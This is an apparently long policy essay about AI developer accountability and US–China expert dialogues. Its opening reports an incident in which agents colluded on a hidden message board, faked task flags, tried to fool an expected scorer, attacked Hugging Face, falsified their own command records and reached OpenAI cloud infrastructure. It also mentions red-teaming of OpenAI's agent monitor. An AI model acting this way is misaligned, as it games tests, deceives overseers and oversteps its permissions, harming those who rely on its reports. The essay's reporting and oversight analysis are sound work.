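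Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a hidden message board the agents had used. It also gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate, to analyse this material.

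The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a "flag" to prove it. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages in a shared software store.

About 1,200 agents ended up on the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI had not switched on any such check. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

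Agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests.

#### Scope and evidence

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six close to ones METR had proposed and one added by OpenAI. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They also left out the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

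Some of these omissions were important. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI published a technical report on the same day that the investigators published theirs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims, so readers can rely only on OpenAI's account for much of what happened outside the agreed scope.

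Within that scope, OpenAI provided better evidence as the investigators raised complaints. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that had used the message board in other ways. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, and produced 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

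This is good evidence that private access is useful. The investigators named a gap in a draft, and OpenAI helped to close it before publication by giving them a thousand more transcripts. An outside critic could have pointed out the same gap but would not have received the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues still had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that no critical steps were missing from a period in late June and early July for which they saw almost no records. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

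#### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the published report to thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some details about how the main model was trained. The investigators said that the published text notes any other redactions important to their conclusions.

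OpenAI also commented on the draft more generally, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

Even so, the public learned things from them that it would probably not have learned from OpenAI. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning. The agents' motives are much easier to judge from thirty extracts than from a company's summary.

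### Embedded evaluators

The investigators had only six days to understand an incident on this scale, and they arrived more than two weeks after it. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for longer, without waiting for something to go wrong. In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

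The most relevant work published since then came from a placement at OpenAI. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Embedded evaluators should produce results like this. But a METR employee had already spent three weeks doing similar work at Anthropic in the spring, six months before the pledges, so the October report is weak evidence that the pledges changed anything.

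METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Its list of publications up to 5 November includes nothing about a permanent placement at either company. METR may have made one without announcing it, or another organisation may have supplied the evaluator.

A permanent evaluator could notice problems that the company had not thought to mention. But someone who works with the same engineers for a year may become more reluctant to embarrass them than a short-term visitor would be, and the company can choose not to renew the placement. The pledges will be worth more if the companies publish who selects the evaluators, which systems they can inspect, whom they may warn and who can remove them.

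### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests. Some people who had talked to Amodei were surprised. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's main funder, said he had understood that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen said a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones.

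Anthropic's public statements were less definite. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had delayed releasing the first Claude partly for this reason. Its scaling policy of September 2023 made the training and release of models conditional on safeguards. Neither document ruled out releasing the best model on the market.

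Nobody could settle the dispute, because there was no agreed wording to compare with the company's actions. "Not pushing the frontier" could mean never training the most capable model, never releasing it, or never releasing one that is far ahead of its rivals. Claude 3 might break the second rule and keep the third, since newer versions of GPT-4 scored higher on some tests than the original that Anthropic used for comparison. Amodei may also have been describing a plan he felt free to change, which his listeners took as a promise. An impression shared by several people is better evidence than one person's, but they may have influenced one another's memories, and their impression does not establish which words he used.

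If a listener had emailed Amodei a one-sentence summary the next day and asked whether it was right, his reply would have answered most of these questions. The reply could have stayed private until someone disputed it.

### Did companies promise Britain early access?

In June 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a private understanding with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had committed to giving "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley summit in November, governments and leading companies supported testing models before and after release.

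In April 2024 Politico reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute had been unable to test most new models before their release. Of the leading companies, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Some critics accused the companies of breaking their word, while others doubted that the companies had ever promised access before release.

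Sunak's words are compatible with both views. "Early" suggests access before public release, but "priority" might mean only preferential access afterwards. He was also describing other people's commitments, and neither side published a signed text that gave a date, a type of access or a list of models. Anthropic did let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, but that doesn't show that anyone had promised such testing a year earlier.

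Companies also make agreements with each other that outsiders cannot read. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Keeping the information itself secret is reasonable, since it could help attackers. But the full agreement is also not public, so outsiders cannot tell what members must share, how soon, or what happens if they don't. An accusation that a company had broken the agreement would be as hard to judge as the two disputes above.

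### Anthropic's public pause pledge

Anthropic's scaling policy previously included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

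Anthropic abandoned the pledge even though it was public. A published policy is not a contract, so a company can rewrite it whenever it is willing to take the criticism. But publication let outsiders compare the two versions, see what had changed and when, and argue about whether the change was justified, without having to establish what Amodei had said in a private conversation more than three years earlier.

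A developer that expects to revise its plans may prefer to give assurances privately, so an adviser should ask whether the developer will publish them. If it refuses, the adviser can still ask for the assurances in writing, along with a duty to tell the adviser if the assurances change.

### Before signing an agreement

An organisation has the most influence over its terms with a company before it signs, while the company still wants something from it. METR's published arrangements include several terms that other organisations can ask for.

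Publication rights matter most. The developer should be able to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but not to approve conclusions. The contract should say this, because an informal understanding like the one METR had with OpenAI would have been no help in a dispute. The contract should also give the developer a fixed time to comment, such as the week METR allowed in its pilot, and let the organisation tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions.

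The contract between a developer and an evaluator should include exceptions for serious danger. METR's earliest agreements gave it no right to warn anyone outside the companies, whatever it found. A usable exception specifies whom the evaluator may warn and when. For example, the contract might let an evaluator inform the UK AI Security Institute if the evaluator finds that a model can disable the company's monitoring and the company has not reported this within three days. A developer will accept such an exception more readily than a general right to go public, and an evaluator who must decide quickly will find it easier to use than a phrase like "in the public interest".

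Access and confidentiality need separate end dates. Access may last three weeks, but a duty of confidentiality with no end date can stop people from speaking for decades. The duty could end for each piece of information once it becomes public, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. For everything else, it could end after a fixed number of years, with a longer period for trade secrets.

Finally, the organisation needs permission to say that the agreement exists. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists relationships with developers among the things its staff may have to keep secret. Even people who want to be open can be unsure what they may say. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* explained some mundane technical reasons why giving METR access to Anthropic's models had been difficult, and added "I think without breaking NDA".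 OpenAI set a useful precedent by agreeing at the outset that the Hugging Face investigators could describe their scope and terms. The permission should also let the organisation say that a company has withdrawn, and on what date, even if it cannot say why.

If a developer refuses all of this, the organisation can still test the developer's public models without its involvement, as METR did in June 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The organisation will learn nothing about unreleased models or internal safeguards, but it can publish everything it finds.

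## Setting up an unofficial dialogue between rival countries

The organiser of an unofficial dialogue between rival countries needs terms that about twenty people, their employers and at least two governments can accept, whereas an evaluator negotiates terms with one company. Guest and colleagues wrote their 2023 guide for one kind of meeting, in which non-officials from at least the United States and China, most with a technical background, discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by accident.

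Guest and colleagues drew on accounts of earlier scientific meetings, two handbooks by experienced track-two practitioners, and their own work in AI governance. They admit they have little experience of AI safety dialogues, and the handbooks are mostly about violent conflicts. The steps below are informed advice, which they did not test by comparing AI dialogues run in different ways.

### Purpose and funder

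A dialogue can aim mainly to produce a result or mainly to build relationships. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, cite a survey of more than 100 projects funded by the United States Institute of Peace. Over 30 per cent aimed to produce proposals that official negotiators could use, and more than half aimed to build trust and understanding. Officials can adopt a proposal and outsiders can inspect it, but drafting it can turn the meeting into a negotiation. Trust makes later cooperation easier, but it takes years to build and leaves little to show a funder.

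An organiser who wants a dialogue to have an effect should also know who will pass on its ideas. Burgess and Burgess (*Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, 2010) describe three ways participants can do this: spread the ideas among their own readers and followers, advise official negotiators, or become negotiators themselves. They also warn against recruiting people whom other organisers have already worn out with similar meetings. Since a dozen track-two dialogues on AI already connect China and the West, a new organiser should first call the people who run them.

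A funder's reputation can damage the meeting even if the funder never interferes, so Guest and colleagues recommend non-partisan foundations. Burgess and Burgess worry more about money running out. Participants who see a promising dialogue stop halfway may conclude that talking to the other side is useless. The organiser can raise money for a whole series before starting, or design the first meeting to be useful even if no second one follows.

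### Choosing the agenda

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already partly agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They sorted 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or type of governance concerned.

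Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject and discussed any disagreements. "Strong" overlap meant most or all of the material agreed. "Moderate" meant some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different views.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | users told too little about a system; unreliable systems | using AI to improve safety; bringing different stakeholders together |
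| Moderate | failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Topics on which the two countries' approaches moderately overlap may be the most useful for a dialogue, because the overlap can hide a misunderstanding. For example, a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed how much a model adds to someone's ability to build a weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. An American and a Chinese expert could therefore both endorse "testing for chemical risks"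 but have different tests in mind.

Siddiqui and colleagues would also leave national security testing to official talks, product reliability to standards bodies, and watermarks to an industry coalition. For track two they suggest newer ideas such as registering powerful models, setting rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power, and using AI to make AI safer.

The American half of the comparison is out of date because it relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, and drew 161 of its 189 quotations from the executive branch. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that common ground does not show where a dialogue would be most valuable. An organiser should repeat the comparison with current documents for the few subjects under consideration, and ask invitees from both countries what they would add.

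The experts Ebner and colleagues consulted thought cooperation was most feasible on training, incident reporting and shared lists of risks, because none of these requires revealing sensitive technical details.

### Participants

Small track-two meetings typically have 15 to 20 participants, according to Fisher and colleagues. Guest and colleagues look for people who understand how hard the problem is, will follow the meeting's rules, can think beyond official positions and have good connections to the organisations the meeting is meant to influence. They also want a mix of views about the other country. A group made up only of doves may get on well but be ignored in both capitals. Burgess and Burgess likewise think talking only to moderates cannot change hardliners' minds, but they would interview people before inviting them, because someone with no interest in progress can ruin a meeting.

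The sources disagree about whom to invite from AI companies. Ebner and colleagues would rather invite model developers than policy staff, since developers make the discussion technically meaningful. Guest and colleagues suggest considering whether to leave out researchers who work directly on making models more capable, because they have the most know-how to give away. Staff who test models or build safeguards are a reasonable compromise.

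Participants from third countries can make the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, but they make consensus harder and may give one side an advantage. Guest and colleagues cite a 2022 count of the ten countries that produced the most AI research. Apart from the United States and China, only India was not a clear American ally. An organiser who picks third-country experts only for their research strength will therefore probably strengthen the American side.

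For a series of meetings, the organiser also has to decide how many participants to replace each time. Regulars know the rules and trust one another, but bringing in newcomers lets more people make contacts.

Participants should tell each other early how much influence they have at home. A scientist may sincerely support a safety measure that her laboratory then ignores. If the others thought she could get it adopted, they may decide that she lied.

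### Venue and language

A meeting in Washington or Beijing is convenient for half the participants and makes it easier to brief officials, but it gives one side a home advantage. Guest and colleagues mention Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries. The organiser should check that participants can get visas before fixing a date, since a government can stop a meeting by refusing them.

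Burgess and Burgess recommend a private place, such as a retreat or a quiet university campus, far enough from participants' offices that they stay for the whole event. It should have somewhere to eat together and somewhere to walk, because conversations that stall at the table often restart outside.

Many Chinese AI researchers speak good English, so the simplest option is to hold the meeting in English and invite only fluent speakers. That excludes some of the best people. Interpreters let those people take part but slow the conversation, and the interpreters need to understand machine learning as well as both languages.

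A glossary helps because some terms are ambiguous in translation. The Chinese word *anquan*, for instance, can mean "safety" or "security", so a sentence about AI *anquan* might concern accidents, hackers or both. Experts from both countries can write the glossary together before the meeting, which gives them an easy first task. Guest and colleagues cite an earlier US–China glossary on nuclear security that seems to have helped cooperation.

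### Facilitation and working groups

A facilitator chairs the discussion and helps participants understand each other. Guest and colleagues take three techniques from Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*:

- **Bring in outside knowledge**, such as a research finding or a policy that some participants have not heard of.
- **Interpret what people have said**, especially when two of them are using the same word differently.
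- **Describe how the meeting itself is going.** Jones once noticed that each side thought its own politics was messy and the other side's was orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. He pointed this out and broke the deadlock.

Facilitators should ask open questions and restate a person's view before responding to it. They should also say at the start why they took the job, because participants who discover a hidden motive later will stop trusting them. Jones advises facilitators to be impartial without pretending to be neutral, so a facilitator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can say so and still treat everyone fairly.

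An unofficial dialogue can sensibly begin with technical questions, which more often have answers that participants can work out together. The broader dispute between the two countries can wait, though Guest and colleagues concede that setting it aside is a drawback, because that dispute matters too.

When the full group is stuck, the facilitator can hand the question to a few people with relevant expertise. Jones gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose unusual shared job might help them make progress where a wider group could not. But a small group chosen because its members get on well may agree on something the rest would reject, so it should report its reasons along with its answer.

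### Deciding what to keep secret

The organiser should settle the secrecy rules before sending invitations, since people need to know the terms to decide whether to come.

Guest and colleagues recommend hiding who said what, partly so that a good proposal does not become controversial because of who suggested it. But readers sometimes need to know the source. If a company's employee proposes a rule that would burden the company's competitors, a reader who sees only "participants suggested" cannot spot the conflict of interest. The organiser can reduce this problem by naming the funder and listing the kinds of employer represented.

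Keeping participants' names secret protects them from attacks at home and stops one controversial participant from discrediting the rest. Publishing the names gives the meeting credibility and lets participants take credit. Guest and colleagues are unsure which is better in general. If the organiser publishes a partial list, each person on it should consent in writing, and nobody should have to explain a refusal.

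Both governments should have the guest list even if the public does not, because officials who find out about the dialogue by accident may think that private citizens are conducting foreign policy without permission. The organiser can send both governments the agenda and guest list on the same day, state that everyone speaks only for themselves, and take legal advice on private diplomacy beforehand. The Chatham House Rule bars revealing who attended, even to governments, so the terms of the dialogue need a written exception that allows the organiser to share the guest list with them.

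Participants also need to consult people at home. Burgess and Burgess say that even a confidential dialogue needs a way for participants to report progress and collect reactions. The terms could let them report any idea but not who said it. Nobody can enforce that rule once an official starts asking questions, so participants should assume that both governments may learn what they said.

The organiser should show participants an outline of the public readout in advance, and tell them who can change the text and by when. Otherwise participants will spend the last afternoon negotiating over what to publish, and someone who dislikes the outcome can block any account of the meeting.

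Guest and colleagues think confidentiality at unofficial expert meetings is worth the reduced accountability. This view is easiest to defend when participants cannot commit anyone to anything, because outsiders then lose little by not hearing the discussion. It is harder to defend if several participants advise ministers or run AI companies.

#### Journalists at Asilomar

In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Many feared it could produce dangerous organisms. Guest and colleagues count 86 participants from American institutions and 53 from elsewhere. The participants discussed safety measures, such as modifying organisms so they could not survive outside a laboratory, and wrote recommendations that the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted.

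The organisers invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, told the researcher Katja Grace decades later that this had made the recommendations more legitimate, because the public could not dismiss the conference as "a secretive meeting of scientists". Berg was judging his own decision, and the recommendations might have been adopted without the reporters there. But the case shows that experts can discuss a dangerous technology in front of reporters and still reach a useful conclusion.

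Asilomar also differed from a US–China dialogue in ways that made openness easier. Most participants came from the United States or its close allies and only a few from the Soviet Union, so hardly anyone risked being called a traitor for attending. They were also proposing rules for research that affected the public, which had good reason to ask how they had decided. Guest and colleagues think candour usually matters more than legitimacy for the meetings they have in mind, but they recommend considering Berg's approach where broad public acceptance is essential. An organiser who wants some of both could admit journalists to prepared talks and close the discussion that follows.

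### Readout and follow-up

A readout can record shared worries, recommend actions or list questions that need research. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes two requests from a 2023 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first calls for coordinated global action on AI safety. The second asks leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Unlike the first, the second is specific enough for readers to check later whether a developer complied, but participants are also more likely to disagree about it.

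Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations. Before participants leave, the organiser should therefore agree with each of them whom they will brief. Burgess and Burgess observe that people seldom change what they do after a short training event if they go straight back to their routines, but do better if they return to discuss what they tried. A follow-up call after a month is an easy way to apply this.

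### Three ways a dialogue can do harm

Guest and colleagues warn that people who hear how dangerous AI could become may mostly remember how powerful it could become. They say that they and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners respond to warnings partly by wanting their own side to build AI faster. They recommend keeping the discussion on accidents that would hurt everyone and avoiding military uses. If a dialogue had this effect, participants would ask during the meeting which country is ahead, and one might later cite the dialogue in a memo asking for more computing power. The organiser can check for it by asking participants privately, before the meeting and six months later, what they think their country should do next, although they may not answer honestly.

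Participants can also lose influence because they met a rival. Organisers can guard against this by including third countries and people with varied political views, avoiding discussion of the wider US–China relationship, and explaining publicly why rivals need to discuss shared dangers. Including varied views does less to protect the meeting's reputation if nobody outside knows who came. Hostile articles are the obvious sign of lost influence, but quieter signs may matter more. An official may stop returning a participant's calls, an employer may refuse permission to travel, or people who enjoyed the first meeting may decline the second without giving a reason.

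The third harm is that participants pass on technical know-how. This could help a rival, speed up AI development, or enable more developers to build dangerous systems. Guest and colleagues think the added risk is small, because researchers who want to share such ideas can already publish them or present them at conferences.

Guest and Williams (2024, *Topics for track IIs*) distinguish information about how to build a system from information about what a country's systems can already do. People can reveal the second kind without meaning to. If someone mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may infer that the models are close to having it. They may infer the same about cyberattack abilities, rightly or wrongly, if one delegation keeps returning to that subject.

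Even safety research can be useful to a rival. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both easier to control and more useful. Guest and Williams suggest subjects that give away less, such as how to prevent accidents when AI systems interact, or how to detect a system behaving strangely. The simplest safeguard is to discuss only published information, but this rules out some of the most valuable evidence, such as problems a developer has seen in an unreleased model.

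Leaked know-how would be the hardest of these harms to detect. An unpublished method described at the meeting might appear in a rival's paper a few months later, but the rival's researchers could have discovered it independently. A company that suddenly stops sending staff may have noticed a leak, or may only fear one. The organiser can at least keep a list of the papers and technical subjects discussed, to check suspected leaks against.

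### A plan for twenty people

Suppose an organiser wants to help with the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026. A foundation with no party ties has paid for two meetings to draft a definition of a serious AI incident and a list of what the first warning should contain.

The organiser invites 18 participants: seven from American institutions, seven from Chinese ones, and one each from India, Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland. Two facilitators bring the total to 20, and three interpreters assist. After agreeing a glossary of 30 terms by email, they meet for three days at a university in Singapore.

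On the first day, each participant studies the published reports on the Hugging Face attack and marks the point at which they would have warned another government. On the second day, participants split into three groups of six to draft definitions. The smaller groups reduce the number of listeners who could leak a speaker's remark from more than twenty to about six. On the third day, the full group compares the drafts and agrees on the readout.

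| Information | Who may have it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, date, place and funder | both governments beforehand, then the public | the organiser publishes them in the readout |
| Full guest list | participants and both governments | both governments receive it on the same day, four weeks ahead |
| Published names | the public | only people who agree in writing, with a note that the list is partial |
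| Who said what | people in the room | nobody repeats it, even to an employer or government |
| Ideas and arguments | anyone | participants may repeat them without identifying the speaker |
| Facilitators' notes | facilitators and one outside evaluator | no recording and no names; the evaluator accepts the same terms |
| Unpublished technical details | nobody | participants leave them out, and the facilitator stops anyone who begins |

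The invitation includes an outline of a one-page readout in English and Chinese, which the organiser will publish within ten days. It will contain:

- the topic, date, place and funder, and how many participants came from each country and type of employer
- the names of those who agreed to be listed
- the proposed definition of a serious incident
- the information a government should send in its first warning, such as the time, the systems affected and whether the incident is continuing
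- any point on which participants disagreed, without saying who took which side
- a statement that participants spoke for themselves and committed no government or company.

Each participant has five days to object to any sentence in the readout. If the organiser cannot resolve an objection, the subject moves to the list of disagreements, so one person can change the readout but not block it. If the group cannot agree on any definition, the organiser publishes the competing versions, and officials could still use them to see where their own talks are likely to stall.

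A month later, the organiser asks each participant whom they briefed and what objections they heard. The second meeting, six months after the first, starts with those objections. If no official or developer has looked at the definition by then, the organiser should tell the funder before spending the rest of the money.

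## The record of US–China expert exchanges on AI

Several groups have run unofficial US–China meetings on AI for years. The best-documented meetings differ in who attends, what stays confidential and what they produce.

| Exchange | Who attends | What stays private | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | academics and former officials | the discussion | ideas for both governments, and public talks by participants |
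| Geneva meetings, July and October 2023 | staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions | the meetings themselves, except from the governments concerned | press reports, but no joint statement |
| Thailand meeting, May 2024, part of a longer series | retired officers, former officials and other experts with close government ties | the discussion, most of the names, and the meeting itself until it was over | draft standards for testing military AI, and briefings for officials |
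| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | senior AI scientists and governance experts | the discussion | a public statement with named signatories |

Concordia AI counted eight track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to spring 2024, two of them about the safety of frontier models. Kimmel cites a count of 12 from the same organisation. Neither figure can include meetings that their organisers kept entirely secret, so the true number may be higher.

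### Three private exchanges

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing mainly covers how AI could start a conflict that neither government wants. In summer 2026 Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, publicly described the dialogue together at a UN conference in Geneva.

Edelman told Brookings that the two sides keep meeting out of mutual interest, without much trust. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who has also taken part, called progress "very jagged" and said that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot. A funder who judged the dialogue by a single meeting could easily have stopped it too early. Neither man named a policy that began in the dialogue, so their account is better evidence that it has lasted than that it has worked.

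AI companies joined the exchanges at two meetings in Geneva in 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises a *Financial Times* report that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts there. One person present said the organisers had first briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China. Participants said the talks let them discuss the risks of AI and encourage investment in safety research. One source argued that agreement among these companies and institutions would make international safety standards much easier to set, and that setting them would be impossible without it.

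Frontier developers took part more directly in this exchange than in the other three. It is also the hardest to verify, because there is no agreed text and the descriptions come from people who spoke anonymously. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the companies changed what it did.

The Thailand group works on military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants, who asked the outlet not to publish until the meeting was over. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who stayed anonymous.

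The former official described an exercise in which a weapon from one fictional country kills a pilot from another. The first country insists that it never meant to fire and that the algorithm went wrong. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the country could already show how it had tested the weapon. The former official considered the exercise an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had wanted to discuss broad principles.

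The group then drafted standards for testing. One problem was how to investigate an accident, since neither country would let the other's inspectors examine its weapons. The standards were meant to reassure each country that the other would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The Americans hoped to move towards a final text in Thailand. The drafts are more concrete than anything known to have come from the Geneva meetings of 2023, but they are not evidence that either military changed its testing.

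### What the scientists asked for

Of these exchanges, the International Dialogues on AI Safety publish the most. The Safe AI Forum organises them, and its director, Fynn Heide, wrote the 2023 handbook for organisers with Guest and Aird. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

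| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should register models above a certain level of capability and require independent audits. Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its overseers about these abilities. |
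| Venice, September 2024 | States should agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies. Developers should demonstrate that their models do not cross red lines. Funders should pay for independent research on verification. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before deployment, backed by internal checks and outside evaluation. States should agree on red lines that they can verify. Both should invest in AI that is safe by design. |

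At Oxford the scientists mostly asked governments to regulate companies at home. They already wanted red lines but didn't list them until Beijing. In Venice they turned to what states should do together in an emergency and how to prove that a model was safe. They still emphasised proof in Shanghai. By then, researchers had published evidence of AI systems deceiving their testers. The series has since continued in London.

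The later requests are harder to meet. A company can decide at any time to spend a third of its research budget on safety, but a red line that two rival governments can verify requires tests both trust. It is also harder to judge whether the later requests have been met. The first Beijing red line forbids self-improvement only when it happens without human approval and help. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, told a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026 that AI systems had begun to help improve themselves. Whether anyone has crossed the line depends on how much of that work humans still do.

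Outsiders can at least have this argument because the signatories put their names to a text. They can also see what Chinese scientists were willing to endorse in public, which is useful to a Western official who doubts that any of them worry about losing control of AI. The statements do not show what the signatories disagreed about or gave up to agree on the text.

### Ideas that governments can disown

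Edelman's main argument for the private format is that it lets experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". American officials relied on the same freedom when they used unofficial meetings to suggest ways to restart military talks with China.

Participants then have to pass the ideas on to officials. The former official in the Thailand group said that they and Shanahan could talk to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". The American team also met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to see them again afterwards. Edelman, who has worked in government, said that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and need someone else to do that work.

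"Total" is too strong, though. If American participants visit the Pentagon before a meeting, the Chinese participants can assume that the Pentagon knows roughly what the Americans will say, and the reverse is presumably true. Each government can deny having made a proposal, but it can hardly claim that the other side's ideas surprised it. Deniability mostly protects each government from the press, legislators and domestic rivals.

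Deniability also makes the exchanges hard to evaluate. An official who adopts an idea from a track-two meeting has good reason to present it as the government's own, and one who rejects it need not explain why. Evaluators therefore have to compare the record of official talks with what is publicly known about the earlier unofficial ones.

### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the summit's results without track-two dialogues. This person said the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders.

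This is a direct claim of influence from someone who was involved, and it describes a plausible mechanism. But the person spoke anonymously and had an interest in the answer. Governments also had other reasons to discuss AI in 2023. ChatGPT had made the subject famous, and China had attended the Bletchley summit two weeks before the San Francisco summit. The company meetings in Geneva also came before the San Francisco summit, but the only public evidence of a connection is the dates and the briefings that officials received.

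The official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Hass called them "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two delegations arrived expecting different agendas and outcomes. He had left government years before, so he was judging as an informed outsider. He also runs a dialogue that could help with such preparation, so the criticism serves his interests.

Poor preparation was probably only part of the problem. Afterwards, the Chinese government publicly objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, while American officials raised China's misuse of AI. With a better agenda, each side would have known in advance what the other would raise, but they would still have disagreed about these issues.

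The Thailand group met at about the same time as the Geneva talks. Its members hoped to inform official talks, but this meeting was too late to prepare anyone for Geneva. Members may have briefed officials after earlier meetings, but if so, those briefings did not prevent the confusion that Hass describes.

### The nuclear agreement of November 2024

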